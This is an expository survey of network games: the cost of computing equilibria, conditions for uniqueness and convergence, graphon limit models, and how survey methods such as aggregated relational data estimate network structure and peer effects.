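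In a connected network, the number of chains grows roughly by a factor of λ_max(A) with every extra link. The discounted terms therefore shrink only if c = αλ_max(A)/N is below 1, so for positive peer effects the contraction condition is necessary as well as sufficient for an equilibrium to exist. If c is 1 or more, no equilibrium exists. Suppose there were one, and let T be the sum of the players' actions, each weighted by the matching entry of the leading eigenvector, which has no negative entries. T would then have to equal cT plus a positive number, which is impossible. Bramoullé and colleagues guarantee an equilibrium by capping actions, for example at 24 hours a day.

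### What one equilibrium costs

Suppose a million players have 20 links each and c = 0.5, so that each neighbour's action has a weight of 0.025. One sweep, in which every player best-responds once, takes about 2 × 10^7 multiplications. Twenty sweeps cut the error about a millionfold and take 4 × 10^8 multiplications, or 0.4 seconds at a billion multiplications a second, although fetching neighbours' actions from memory will slow this down. The lists of neighbours fit in 80 megabytes at four bytes per entry.

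Stronger peer effects require more sweeps. The same accuracy takes 132 sweeps at c = 0.9 and 1,375 at c = 0.99, but even 1,375 sweeps take only about half a minute of multiplications. One equilibrium of a well-behaved sparse game can therefore be computed quickly, even with a million unknowns.

For a dense network with a million players, the matrix has 10^12 entries and takes up about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per entry. One sweep takes 10^12 multiplications, so twenty sweeps would take between five and six hours at the same speed, if the computer could read the matrix fast enough. Solving the linear system by standard elimination takes about N³/3 multiplications, which is a third of a second for 1,000 players and more than ten years for a million.

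Some dense networks have a structure that removes most of this computation. In Ballester and colleagues' model, each player gains from the efforts of a few friends and loses equally from everyone's effort, as when more total crime lowers each criminal's returns. Every player affects every other, so the full matrix of effects is dense. But the equilibrium can be computed from the sparse friendship network. Each player's effort is their Bonacich centrality in that network multiplied by a common factor, which depends only on the sum of the centralities.

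Structure also affects how large a game can be solved for other kinds of game. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025) presents a solver for general games that works on medium-sized games but not large ones, mainly because their payoff tables cannot be built. By contrast, *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games* (2026) reports millisecond running times for an algorithm on resource-allocation games with 1,000 players and 11 actions per player. These games have 11^1000 combinations of actions, but the algorithm's running time grows only with the square of the number of players. Neither paper tests linear-quadratic network games.

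### Negative peer effects and potential games

Contraction is a stricter condition than uniqueness requires when players offset their neighbours' actions. Suppose four players are all linked to one another, again with α = −2 and θ = 1, so that c = 1.5. If everyone starts at 0 and all respond at once, their actions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The game still has a unique equilibrium, in which everyone chooses 0.4.

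Best responses do converge if the players move one at a time. The first sweep gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the second gives about 0.56, 0.53, 0.39 and 0.26. This works because the game has a potential, a single function of all the actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes action. For symmetric links and a common α, the potential is

φ(s) = Σ_i (θ_i s_i − s_i²/2) + (α/2N) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij s_i s_j.

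Each best response raises φ unless the player is already at their best action. Bramoullé and colleagues show that if α is negative and |α||λ_min|/N < 1, where λ_min is the lowest eigenvalue of A, then φ has a single peak and the game has a unique equilibrium. λ_min is negative, and its absolute value is never larger than the highest eigenvalue. When everyone is linked to everyone else, λ_min is −1 for any number of players, while the highest eigenvalue is N − 1.

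Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks that each have six players, nine links and three links per player. One is bipartite, with each player linked to all three players on the other side. The other is a prism, made of two triangles with each corner linked to the matching corner of the other triangle. Both have a largest eigenvalue of 3, so the contraction condition gives the same result for both. The lowest eigenvalue is −3 for the bipartite network and −2 for the prism. If each neighbour's action lowers a player's best response by 0.4 times the size of that action, the prism has one equilibrium and the bipartite network has three. In the bipartite network, lower actions on one side raise actions on the other, which lowers the first side's actions further. In the prism, two neighbours of the same player may be linked to each other, so their reactions partly cancel out.

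A unique equilibrium may still take many steps to compute. Suppose 1,000 players are all linked and each neighbour's action has a weight of −0.5. Gradient ascent on φ, with the best fixed step size, takes about 6,900 steps to guarantee a millionfold reduction in error. The multiplications take only seconds at this size, but the number of steps grows in proportion to N, and the computation per step grows with N².

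### Games without a potential

A potential requires that two linked players affect each other equally, or that rescaling their payoffs can make the effects equal. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, drop this requirement. They start from the marginal cost of extra effort, which in the linear-quadratic game is F_i(s) = s_i − αz_i − θ_i. A profile s* is an equilibrium exactly when

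F(s*)·(s − s*) ≥ 0 for every feasible s.

This is a variational inequality. In the linear-quadratic game, it means that marginal cost is zero for every player who chooses a positive action and nonnegative for every player who chooses zero. The same formulation covers players who divide a budget between several activities.

Exactly one equilibrium exists if F is strongly monotone, meaning that for some μ > 0, (F(s) − F(s′))·(s − s′) is at least μ times the squared distance between s and s′ for all s and s′. Best responses can still fail to converge. Parise and Ozdaglar make one player in the fully linked game of four imitate the others, with a weight of 1.5 on each neighbour, while the rest keep their weight of −0.5. F remains strongly monotone, and in the only equilibrium the imitator chooses about 1.53 and each of the others about 0.12, but best responses oscillate whether the players move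 simultaneously or in turn.

The projection method solves the problem by taking smaller steps. It replaces s with s − τF(s) and sets any negative action to 0. With τ = 1 it is the same as a simultaneous round of best responses, but under strong monotonicity it converges for any small enough τ. In the example with the imitator, it converges from every starting point with τ = 0.2. The method is a less convincing description of behaviour than best responses, because someone has to choose τ and the players have to limit how far they adjust, but neither matters to an analyst who only wants the equilibrium.

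Parise and Ozdaglar also give a condition for one-sided influence that replaces the eigenvalue with the largest total weight any player puts on others. Suppose 10,000 people all watch one trendsetter, who watches nobody, and each puts the same weight on the trendsetter. The norm that replaces λ_max for an asymmetric network is then 100 times that weight, so the contraction argument requires the weight to be below 0.01. The largest total weight any player puts on others is just the weight on the trendsetter, so their condition guarantees that best responses converge for any weight below 1.

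*A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) also links uniqueness to the lowest eigenvalue without assuming a particular payoff formula. Parise and Ozdaglar give a counterexample in which players offset their neighbours' actions to different degrees. It meets the lowest-eigenvalue condition, but F is not strongly monotone. They prove uniqueness for such games from a weaker property of F, but this property does not ensure that the projection method converges.

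For the linear-quadratic game, the guarantees are as follows.

| Condition | Unique equilibrium | Simultaneous best responses converge | Best responses in turn converge | Small projected steps converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction, c < 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Largest total weight on others below 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest-eigenvalue condition, symmetric links, common α < 0 | Yes | Not always | Yes | Yes |
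| F strongly monotone, no potential | Yes | Not always | Not always | Yes |

### When there are several equilibria

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails them may still have only one equilibrium. In one of Parise and Ozdaglar's nonlinear examples, two players compete in a race, and each responds to the other's effort z with effort 1 + γz(5 − z), capped at 5. The conditions guarantee uniqueness for γ below 0.2, but the equilibrium remains unique until γ reaches about 0.487. Above that value, there are two more equilibria, in which one player works hard and the other does little.

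When a game has several equilibria, which one the computer finds depends on how it searches. The bipartite network of six players with weight −0.4 has three. In one, everyone chooses about 0.45, but a small disturbance can push play away from it. In the other two, one side chooses 1 and the other chooses 0. If everyone starts at 0, the side that moves first ends at 1. Trying many starting points and orders of moves can reveal several equilibria, but repeatedly reaching the same one does not prove that it is the only one.

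Bramoullé and colleagues give a method that finds all equilibria for almost every strength of peer effects. For each subset of players, it solves the linear system that applies when only those players are active, then checks that their actions are not negative and that every other player prefers to stay at 0. With 30 players, there are about a billion subsets to check. No method could list every equilibrium quickly in all cases, because there may be too many to list. For example, ten separate copies of the bipartite network have only 60 players in total but 3^10 = 59,049 equilibria.

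### Repeated solutions and missing links

Even when a single equilibrium is quick to compute, an optimisation that must recompute it for every candidate is slow. Testing 10,000 policies on the million-player sparse game, at 0.4 seconds each, takes over an hour, and 10,000 trials are far too few to search over a million separate adjustments to incentives. Estimation can be harder still when there are several equilibria. One standard approach treats every equilibrium as equally likely, which, as Bramoullé and colleagues point out, requires counting the equilibria while searching for the best-fitting parameters.

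All the methods in this section also require knowing A, and a faster solver cannot make up for missing links. If a survey of the three-player line misses one of the two links, the middle player's computed action falls from 1.951 to 1.429, and the action of the player who now appears isolated falls from 1.585 to 1. The error cannot be detected from the output, because these values are the exact solution of the recorded game.

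## Choosing a limit model for a dense network

Every direct method needs the adjacency matrix. A limit model replaces the matrix with a shorter description of which players tend to be linked. The level of detail in that description determines what players in the model respond to and how many numbers the analyst has to estimate.

The coarsest model links every pair of players with the same probability p, so this one number describes the network. In a very large population, everyone then faces the same local aggregate, p times the average action. Games in which everyone responds to such a population average are called mean-field games.

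A block model divides the players into K groups, and the chance of a link between two players depends on their groups. Each player responds to a weighted sum of the K group averages, where each weight is the group's population share times the link rate with that group. Describing the network takes K(K + 1)/2 link rates and K − 1 group shares, which is 13 numbers for four groups and 229 for twenty.

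In a graphon model, each player has a type x between 0 and 1 instead of belonging to a group. The graphon W(x, y) gives the strength or probability of a link between types x and y. Each type responds to its own weighted average of everyone's actions. In general, no finite list of numbers describes W.

The crowd model can be right even when link rates differ. *Stochastic Graphon Games* (Carmona, Cooney and colleagues, 2019) proves that the crowd model's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the finer model whenever all players have the same payoffs and the same total link weight. Suppose two equal groups have link rates of 0.6 within a group and 0.2 between groups, so that each player is linked to 40% of the population on average. In the linear-quadratic game with α = 1 and θ = 1, the crowd model with p = 0.4 and the two-group model both predict that everyone chooses about 1.67. If θ is 1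 in one group and 2 in the other, the crowd model predicts actions of 2 and 3, while the two-group model predicts 1.875 and 3.125. The predictions differ because the crowd model does not account for the more active players mostly influencing one another.

### Drawing a network from a graphon

A graphon can also be used to generate a random network. Each of the N players gets a type drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Each pair of players with types x and y is then linked with probability W(x, y), independently of the other pairs. Parise and Ozdaglar use three examples.

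The constant graphon W(x, y) = p gives every pair the same chance of a link, as in the crowd model.

The second graphon has two communities, with 75% and 25% of the population. W equals 0.8 when both types belong to the same community and 0.1 otherwise. Members of the larger community are linked on average to 62.5% of the population, and members of the smaller one to 27.5%.

The third is W(x, y) = min(x, y)(1 − max(x, y)), which Parise and Ozdaglar offer as a model of location, where x is a homeowner's position along a street. For a given homeowner, the chance of a link falls with distance. A homeowner at x expects links to a share x(1 − x)/2 of the population, so among 1,000 people, someone in the middle expects about 125 links and someone at x = 0.1 expects about 45. The formula describes the ends of the street poorly, because a homeowner at x = 0.01 has less than a 1% chance of a link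 even to the people next door.

The numbering of types carries no information. *Centrality measures for graphons* (Avella-Medina, Parise and colleagues, 2017) points out that rearranging the types without changing the sizes of sets leaves the distribution of random networks unchanged. An analyst fitting a graphon to links alone can therefore recover it only up to such a rearrangement.

### Graphons as limits of growing networks

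Any finite network can be represented as a step function on the unit square. *Convergent Sequences of Dense Graphs I* describes the construction, which divides the square into N × N equal cells and gives cell (i, j) the value A_ij. A graphon is the limit of these step functions as a dense network grows.

One way to define convergence uses small patterns. Pick two players at random and record how often they have a link, pick three and record how often they form a triangle, and so on for every finite pattern. A sequence of networks converges if each of these frequencies converges. Lovász and Szegedy proved in *Limits of dense graph sequences* that there is then a graphon W that gives all the limiting frequencies, and that every graphon is the limit of some sequence. For triangles, the limiting frequency is

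∫∫∫ W(x, y) W(y, z) W(x, z) dx dy dz.

In the two-community example, 53.75% of pairs are linked and about 22.9% of triples form triangles. A constant graphon with the same share of links has triangles in only 15.5% of triples, so counting triangles distinguishes the two models.

The other definition uses the cut distance. Two networks on the same N players may have different numbers of links between a set of players S and a set of players T. The cut distance is the largest such difference over all choices of S and T, divided by N². *Very large graphs* (2009) illustrates it with two independent random networks, each linking every pair with probability 1/2. They differ on roughly half of all pairs, but their cut distance is very likely to be of order 1/√N, because the differences nearly cancel out between any two large sets.

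When networks have no common list of players, the cut distance between them is measured after relabelling the players to make it as small as possible. *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time* (2026) notes that networks converge to a continuous graphon exactly when their cut distance from it goes to zero under some relabelling.

Cut distance suits games in which players respond to sums over many neighbours, because errors in individual links can cancel out in those sums as they can in cut distance. However, a small cut distance gives little information about any particular player. For example, linking one isolated player to everyone changes the cut distance by at most 2/N but completely changes that player's aggregate. Convergence in cut distance therefore supports statements about nearly all players rather than all of them.

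Relabelling moves each player's payoff function along with the player, and Otsuka considers the resulting limits hard to interpret as games. He uses a stricter definition, in which the step functions for the network and the payoffs must converge at almost every point. He proves that, under this definition, a profile is an equilibrium of the limit game exactly when it is the limit of approximate equilibria of large finite games.

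Otsuka's stricter definition of convergence excludes many common networks. A sequence of zeros and ones can converge only to 0 or 1, so networks drawn from the constant graphon 1/2 never converge to it under this definition. His theorem applies to networks whose entries are link strengths between 0 and 1. For zero-one networks drawn at random, the analyst needs results such as Parise and Ozdaglar's, which rely on averaging over many links.

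### The graphon game

In the graphon game, a strategy profile is a function s on the interval from 0 to 1, and s(x) is the action of player x. The local aggregate becomes

z(x) = ∫ W(x, y) s(y) dy,

and payoffs depend on s(x), z(x) and θ(x) in the same way as in the finite game.

Graphon games, which replace N unknown actions with an unknown function, are in general no easier to solve than finite network games. Parise and Ozdaglar assign each player in a finite game an interval of length 1/N and prove that a list of actions is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the matching step function is an equilibrium of the graphon game with the matching step graphon. Every finite network game can therefore be written as a graphon game, so if a family of finite games is hard to solve, its graphon versions are too.

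The dimension falls only if W has a simple structure: low rank, few blocks, or enough smoothness for a short approximation.

### How low rank reduces the unknowns

The operation that turns s into z is the graphon operator. An eigenfunction ψ of this operator is a function that it only rescales, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ. If only r eigenvalues are nonzero, then W has rank r and

W(x, y) = λ₁ψ₁(x)ψ₁(y) + … + λᵣψᵣ(x)ψᵣ(y),

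where each eigenfunction has length 1 and any two are orthogonal. Substituting this into the definition of z gives

z(x) = λ₁c₁ψ₁(x) + … + λᵣcᵣψᵣ(x), with cₖ = ∫ ψₖ(y) s(y) dy.

The r numbers c₁, …, cᵣ determine every player's aggregate. Write b(z, θ) for the best response to z by a player with return θ. In equilibrium s(y) = b(z(y), θ(y)), so the unknowns solve r equations:

cₖ = ∫ ψₖ(y) b(z(y), θ(y)) dy, for k = 1, …, r.

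Once the analyst has the r numbers, each player's action follows from that player's own θ and z. The actions can still vary in complicated ways because θ can. The reduction also works for nonlinear best responses, although the equations may then have several solutions.

In a block model, the eigenfunctions are constant within each group, so z takes at most K values. The rank is at most K and is lower if, for example, two groups have the same link rates with everyone. K aggregates are still enough when players in the same group have different θs.

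A graphon can also have low rank with a continuum of types. Avella-Medina and colleagues show that a graphon has at most m nonzero eigenvalues if it is a sum of m products, each a function of x times a function of y. The simplest case, W(x, y) = v(x)v(y), has rank 1. Every player's aggregate is then proportional to their expected number of neighbours, and a single number determines the equilibrium. Parise and Ozdaglar choose v so that expected numbers of neighbours follow a power law, which they describe as common in social networks. In their example, though, the best-connected player expects less than twice as many neighbours as the worst-connected one, so the example lacks the very large hubs usually associated with power laws.

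The location graphon has infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, but they shrink quickly. The k-th is 1/(k²π²), so the first four are about 0.101, 0.025, 0.011 and 0.006. Keeping only the first three eigenfunctions gives a root-mean-square error in the aggregates of at most 0.6% of the root-mean-square action. Dividing the street into K equal blocks also works. Replacing W with its value at the middle of each pair of blocks changes W by at most 1/K, so guaranteeing the same accuracy with this bound takes 158 blocks.

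Without smoothness, the guarantee is much weaker. The squares of a graphon's eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 1/ε² of them can exceed ε in absolute value. An accuracy of 0.1 therefore requires at most 100 numbers, however large the population, but an accuracy of 0.01 could require 10,000. In that case, solving a 1,000-player game directly would involve fewer unknowns than solving the limit model.

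The limit discards the network's small eigenvalues. If each pair of 1,000 players is linked with probability 1/2, the adjacency matrix divided by 1,000 has one eigenvalue near 0.5, and the rest are no larger than about 0.03. The constant graphon keeps the large eigenvalue and replaces the others with zero.

### When the limit game has an equilibrium

Parise and Ozdaglar assume that payoffs are smooth and strongly concave in a player's own action, meaning that their curvature never falls below some positive level, and they limit how strongly the aggregate can affect marginal payoffs. An equilibrium exists if all players choose from the same bounded range. If the contraction condition holds with W's largest eigenvalue in place of λ_max(A)/N, a unique equilibrium exists even if actions have no upper limit. For the linear-quadratic game, this condition is |α|λ_max(W) < 1.

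| Graphon | Rank | Largest eigenvalue | Contraction holds for \|α\| below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant p | 1 | p | 1/p |
| Two communities | 2 | 0.605 | 1.65 |
| Location | Infinite | 0.101 | 9.87 |

Otsuka's existence theorem requires convex, compact strategy sets and payoffs that are continuous and quasi-concave, meaning that the actions giving a player at least any chosen payoff form a convex set. It does not require smoothness, strong concavity or a symmetric graphon. Strategies can be infinite-dimensional, such as a plan for every moment of a day.

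These weaker assumptions do not guarantee uniqueness. In one of Otsuka's examples, a player facing aggregate z maximizes their payoff with any action from λz to λz + 1, where λ is the strength of peer effects. With λ = 0.5 and a constant graphon of 0.4, everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium. Everyone choosing 1.25 is also an equilibrium, because the aggregate is then 0.5 and any action from 0.25 to 1.25 is a best response. There are infinitely many others, even though peer effects are weak. An analyst who relies on Otsuka's theorem therefore has to choose between equilibria or find them all. *Graphon Games with Multiple Equilibria* provides methods for low-rank graphons with polynomial best responses and for block models with finitely many actions.

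Carmona and colleagues give each player a state that depends on the player's action, the player's aggregate and a random shock. Players respond to their neighbours' states rather than their actions. A firm's price, for instance, may depend on its own output and its competitors' prices. Each player's aggregate therefore depends on other players' aggregates. Suppose a player's state is the action plus half the aggregate, and every pair has a link strength of 0.8. If the average action is 1, the aggregate solves z = 0.8(1 + 0.5z), which gives 1.33, compared with 0.8 if players responded to actions.

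In the continuum, independent shocks average out, so each player faces a fixed aggregate. Describing a separate shock for every point of an interval takes more probability theory, but the proof that an equilibrium exists is short. Averaging through W turns any bounded set of profiles into one that finitely many profiles can approximate to any accuracy. Schauder's fixed-point theorem then gives an equilibrium if costs are smooth and strongly convex, the effects of actions and aggregates on states are bounded, and the feedback is weak enough.

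Carmona and colleagues give two separate conditions for a unique equilibrium. One is a contraction condition that reduces to Parise and Ozdaglar's when a player's state is just the action plus noise. The other is a monotonicity condition adapted from mean-field games. In one of their examples, each player's best response is −2 times the average action. The contraction condition fails, but the monotonicity condition holds, so the equilibrium is unique.

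### What the players know

In the finite Nash equilibrium, each player responds to their neighbours' actual actions. But players may have to act before they know who their neighbours will be. If they know only their own type and the graphon, the appropriate finite model is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each type's action maximises its expected payoff given how the other types behave.

In their *Supplement to “Graphon Games”* (2023), Parise and Ozdaglar prove that for linear-quadratic payoffs the graphon equilibrium is exactly such a Bayesian equilibrium, for any number of players. The aggregate is normalized by N − 1, the number of other players. It enters the payoff linearly, so only its expected value matters. Each other player has a random type y, plays s(y) and is linked to a player of type x with probability W(x, y), so the expected aggregate for type x is ∫ W(x, y)s(y) dy, the same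 z(x) as in the graphon game.

With other payoffs, variation around the expected aggregate also matters. The graphon equilibrium is then an ε-Bayesian equilibrium under Parise and Ozdaglar's smoothness conditions. If players know the population exceeds M, ε is of order √(log M/M).

Suppose p = 0.5, α = 1 and θ = 1. Players who know only p all choose 2. In a game with 100 players who can see the network, someone with 60 neighbours chooses about 2.2 and someone with 40 chooses about 1.8. The two finite games have different equilibria but the same limit, because the share of the population each player is linked to approaches one half as the population grows.

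Players may instead know their degree, which is how many neighbours they have. A strategy then assigns an action to each possible degree. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) studies this case. One of its examples is a person who is deciding whether to get vaccinated and can predict how many people they will meet, but not which ones.

Limiting what players know about the network can remove equilibria that depend on its details. When players know the whole network, the best-shot game has two pure equilibria on any star, including the three-player line. If players know only their own degree, and their neighbours' degrees are independent of it, then in the symmetric equilibrium players with degrees below a threshold buy and those with degrees above it rely on others.

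For example, suppose the book costs half of what it is worth, and a neighbour's number of other neighbours follows a Poisson distribution with mean 4. Players with fewer than three neighbours buy, those with more than three do not, and those with exactly three buy with probability about 0.78. Limited information does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. In the version where players want to match their neighbours, there can be one equilibrium in which everyone chooses 0 and another in which well-connected players choose 1.

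A player's degree does not always reveal their type. In the earlier example of two equal groups, players in both groups expect links to 40% of the population. In a rank-1 graphon, however, a player's expected degree determines everything about their links that matters for the aggregate.

### Matching the model to the network

These models all assume a dense network, in which each player's number of neighbours grows in proportion to N. The cut distance between any two very large networks with few links is close to zero, so they share the limit W = 0, under which nobody influences anyone. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) points out that most large real networks are sparse. Networks in which players have only a few neighbours need a local limit instead.

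For dense networks, the choice depends on which differences between players affect their aggregates.

| Model | When it fits | Players respond to | Description of the network | Unknowns in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd | All pairs have the same link rate, or players have equal total link weight and the same payoffs | The average action | 1 number | 1 |
| K groups | Link rates depend on a few known groups | A weighted sum of K group averages | K(K + 1)/2 + K − 1 numbers | At most K |
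| Rank-r graphon | Types vary continuously, but a few patterns explain the links | A combination of r weighted averages | r eigenvalues and r functions | r |
| Smooth graphon of higher rank | Link rates change gradually with a trait such as location | An average weighted by type | A function of two variables | Depends on the accuracy needed |
| Full finite network | Individual links matter, or no simple pattern fits | Their actual neighbours | Up to N(N − 1)/2 links | N |

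## Measuring the network: what a full map costs and what less data can support

A limit model needs fewer numbers than the full adjacency matrix, but the analyst still has to estimate them from data. To map a village fully, researchers must list every household, ask each one to name its contacts, and match every name to the list. Breza, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2020), in *Using Aggregated Relational Data to Feasibly Identify Network Structure without Network Data*, give a sample budget for 120 Indian villages, prepared by the research organisation J-PAL South Asia. A full map would cost $189,164 and take 8.2 months. A survey collecting aggregated relational data, which record how many of a household's contacts have some trait but not who they are, would cost $34,512 and take 3.2 months.

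| Budget item | Full map | Aggregated data |
|---|---|---|
| Census | $29,904 | $12,816 |
| Interviews about links | $84,954 | $4,486 |
| Data entry and matching of names | $14,284 | $0 |
| Staff, tablets, travel and overheads | about $60,000 | about $17,200 |
| Total | $189,164 | $34,512 |

The saving is 82% if the cheaper survey interviews 30% of households, and still more than 70% if it interviews all of them.

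Some networks cannot realistically be mapped in full, whatever the budget. Banks keep their dealings with each other confidential, people in high-risk groups may not want to name their contacts, and Breza and colleagues saw no hope of mapping all of Hyderabad. Maps also go out of date. Six years after a randomised introduction of microfinance in Hyderabad, households in the treated neighbourhoods had fewer links than those elsewhere, so a map made before a policy may not describe the network after it. If links change during the survey, the map will combine links from different dates.

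### Missing links and the estimated peer effect

Suppose a survey misses half of all links at random, and the analyst estimates the peer effect α from the sum of each player's recorded neighbours' actions. The recorded sum is on average half the true sum, so the estimate doubles. *Estimating Social Network Models with Missing Links* (Lewbel, Qu and Tang, 2023) proves that if a share p of links is missing at random, the estimate tends to α/(1 − p). This assumes that the survey records no false links and that the analyst has valid instruments, variables that predict the neighbours' actions but are unrelated to the errors in the model. The estimated effects of players' own characteristics stay correct.

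Researchers can estimate p, the share of links a report omits, from two separate reports of the same links. If the reports omit links independently, the share of the first report's links that also appear in the second estimates 1 − p for the second. Lewbel and colleagues treated whether household A visited B and whether B visited A as two reports of one link.

An inflated α does little harm if the analyst uses it with the same incomplete map. In a large population with a link rate of 0.5, α = 0.9 and θ = 1, everyone chooses 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82. A survey that misses half the links gives a link rate of 0.25 and an estimated α of 1.8. Their product is still 0.45, so the predicted action is correct. But if the analyst combines the inflated α with the true link rate from a better survey, the predicted action is 10.

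The bias can go in the opposite direction when players respond to the average of their neighbours' actions. If some neighbours are missing from the data at random, the measured average stays about the same size but becomes noisier, which tends to make its estimated effect too small. *Estimating Peer Effects Using Partial Network Data* (Boucher and Houndetoungan, 2025) examines school achievement using Add Health, a large survey of American adolescents. About 45% of the friendship nominations within schools were coded with error, and the corrected peer effect was 1.5 times larger than the uncorrected one.

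### Interviewing only some of the players

Links also go missing when researchers interview only some of the players, as most do. *Econometrics of Sampled Networks* (Chandrasekhar and Lewis, 2016) reports a median sampling rate of 42% in applied work. It compares two designs that interview a random share ψ of the players. An induced sample records only links between two interviewed players, a share ψ² of all links. A star sample records every link that an interviewed player has, a share of 1 − (1 − ψ)². When researchers interview a third of the players, the induced sample captures about 11% of links and the star sample about 56%.

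Chandrasekhar and Lewis simulated villages of 250 households that resembled mapped Indian villages, and estimated how outcomes depended on network statistics such as the average number of links. When they sampled a third of the households, the estimates were off by 90% on average in regressions across villages and by 63% in regressions across households.

The worst error, 260%, came from using the largest eigenvalue of an induced sample. The largest eigenvalue of a partial map cannot exceed that of the full network, so the contraction condition can appear to hold when it fails. In the two-community example from the previous section, the largest eigenvalue is 0.605. If α = 2, the contraction factor is 1.21 and the linear-quadratic game has no equilibrium. With half the links missing, the factor appears to be half as large, 0.605, and best responses on the recorded network converge to an equilibrium,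 although the true game has none.

An induced sample, which records the links among a random sample of players, is much more useful for fitting a graphon. It is a smaller network drawn from the same graphon, so its density estimates the true link rate as long as the analyst divides by the number of interviewed players instead of N. By contrast, if interviewees forget a share p of their links at random, the estimated graphon is (1 − p)W instead of W.

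To correct the regressions, Chandrasekhar and Lewis fit a model of link formation to the observed pairs in each village. They use the model to fill in the missing links many times and average the network statistic over the results. In the simulations with a third of households sampled, this cut the median error to 5.7% across villages and 1.4% across households. With real village networks, where the link model was only an approximation, the median error was 9% for star samples and 32% for induced samples.

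Two studies of how a microfinance programme spread in 43 Indian villages corrected for missing links but, using different specifications, found peer effects of opposite sign. In Chandrasekhar and Lewis's uncorrected estimates, a neighbour's decision to join appeared to lower a household's chance of joining by 2.7 percentage points or raise it by 4.7 points, depending on how the analysis used the sampled data. Their corrected estimate was a fall of 7 points. Lewbel and colleagues found that a linked household's participation raised a household's own participation rate by about 4.6%.

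### Turning counts into link probabilities

To collect aggregated relational data, Breza and colleagues interview a random sample of households, for example 30% of the village. Each household lists its contacts privately and answers five to eight questions about them, such as how many had malaria, typhoid or cholera in the past six months. A short census then records the same traits and basic demographics for every household.

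The answers locate each household in an abstract social space. Suppose a respondent has 20 contacts and 10% of the village has some trait. If the trait had nothing to do with who knows whom, the respondent would know roughly two people with it. An answer of five suggests that the respondent is socially close to that group. Answers about several groups narrow down the respondent's position, much as distances to several landmarks would.

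In the model, household i has a sociability ν_i and a position z_i on a sphere, and the probability of a link between i and j is proportional to

exp(ν_i + ν_j + ζ z_i·z_j).

The product z_i·z_j is larger when the two positions are closer, and ζ measures how much closeness matters. The number of contacts that household i reports in group k is approximately Poisson. Its mean is the household's expected number of contacts, times the group's share of links, times a factor for closeness. The fitting procedure searches for sociabilities, positions and group locations that make the reported counts likely. It fixes the locations of a few groups in advance, because rotating the whole sphere would not change any distance.

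Households outside the sample get a weighted average of the values for interviewed households with similar demographics. The model then gives a link probability for every pair of households, and the analyst can draw as many networks from it as needed.

These probabilities can serve as a graphon in which a player's type consists of sociability and position. The graphon has infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, but they can shrink quickly. If ζ = 1 and positions are spread evenly over the sphere, independently of sociability, every eigenvalue after the ninth is less than 1% of the largest. About nine unknowns would then be enough to compute an accurate limit equilibrium.

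### Comparisons with mapped networks

Breza and colleagues tested the method on two field experiments. In a savings experiment in 30 villages, some savers had a monitor, a villager who received reports on their progress. The researchers had nearly complete maps of these villages' networks and asked whether better-connected monitors had more effect. In the Hyderabad microfinance experiment, they had no map, but a survey had measured how many of each household's links were "supported", meaning that the two linked households shared a contact.

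| Estimated effect (standard error) | Map or direct measurement | Aggregated data |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's signalling value on log savings | 0.254 (0.087) | 0.185 (0.093) |
| Monitor's centrality on beliefs about the saver | 0.050 (0.015) | 0.034 (0.016) |
| Microfinance on the share of supported links | −0.066 (0.032) | −0.090 (0.054) |

Breza and colleagues conclude that researchers would have reached similar findings from aggregated data alone. The signs agree, but both savings estimates from aggregated data are about 30% smaller than those from the map. Breza and colleagues constructed the counts for the savings experiment from the map, so this test leaves out the mistakes people make when they count their contacts. The Hyderabad test used real survey answers, and its estimate from aggregated data was too imprecise to rule out no effect at the 5% level.

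Breza and colleagues also report that the method matched a range of network characteristics in 75 Indian villages. It does well on the number of links, path lengths across the whole network and the largest eigenvalue. It does worst on clustering around individual households, where its estimates stay near the average whatever the household's true value. For networks of 200 to 1,000 households, they recommend interviewing at least 20% of them.

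The sphere also limits which networks the model can represent. At most four points on a sphere can all be the same distance apart, so the model will poorly fit a network of five tight-knit groups that mix equally with one another. Breza and colleagues warn that it may also poorly fit hierarchies and two-sided networks. In very sparse networks, the counts may be too small to estimate anyone's position well.

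### When the groups are known

If the analyst knows which groups matter, they can estimate a block model by dividing average contact counts by community sizes. In the earlier two-community graphon, with 750 people in one community and 250 in the other, members of the larger community report an average of about 600 contacts in their own community and 25 in the other. The estimated link rates are therefore 0.8 within the larger community and 0.1 between the two. Interviewing 50 members of the larger community covers 12,500 cross-community pairs, so the estimate of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.003 if links are independent and people report them correctly.

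The two communities' answers also provide a check. Members of the smaller community should report about 75 contacts each in the larger one, because 750 × 25 and 250 × 75 both give 18,750 links. A large difference between the two totals would show that one community reports its contacts less completely than the other. The check cannot detect an error that both communities make equally, such as forgetting a fifth of their contacts.

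Parise and Ozdaglar show in a case study that aggregated data are enough to estimate a block model with four communities. They simulated 80 networks from such a model, so the study does not test whether real networks have this structure.

### When the groups are hidden

Counts can miss communities that cut across the groups in the questionnaire. Tseng (2026), in *Identifiable link probabilities from aggregated relational data*, considers a city with two districts, where half of each district's residents belong to one hidden community and half to the other. Residents are slightly more likely to know members of their own community. But everyone has the same expected number of acquaintances in each district, so average answers do not reveal who belongs to which community. Tseng proves that as the city grows, the smallest achievable worst-case error in estimating the link probabilities is the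 same with all the answers as with none.

Asking about more groups improves the results only slowly. If each group is evenly split between the two communities, the number of groups must grow faster than the population to the power 2/3 to reliably find every possible pair of communities. For a million residents, this power is 10,000, so each resident might have to answer more than 10,000 questions about groups of fewer than 100 people. The requirement is much weaker if people's communities are random with respect to the survey groups, because chance differences in the groups' composition provide information.

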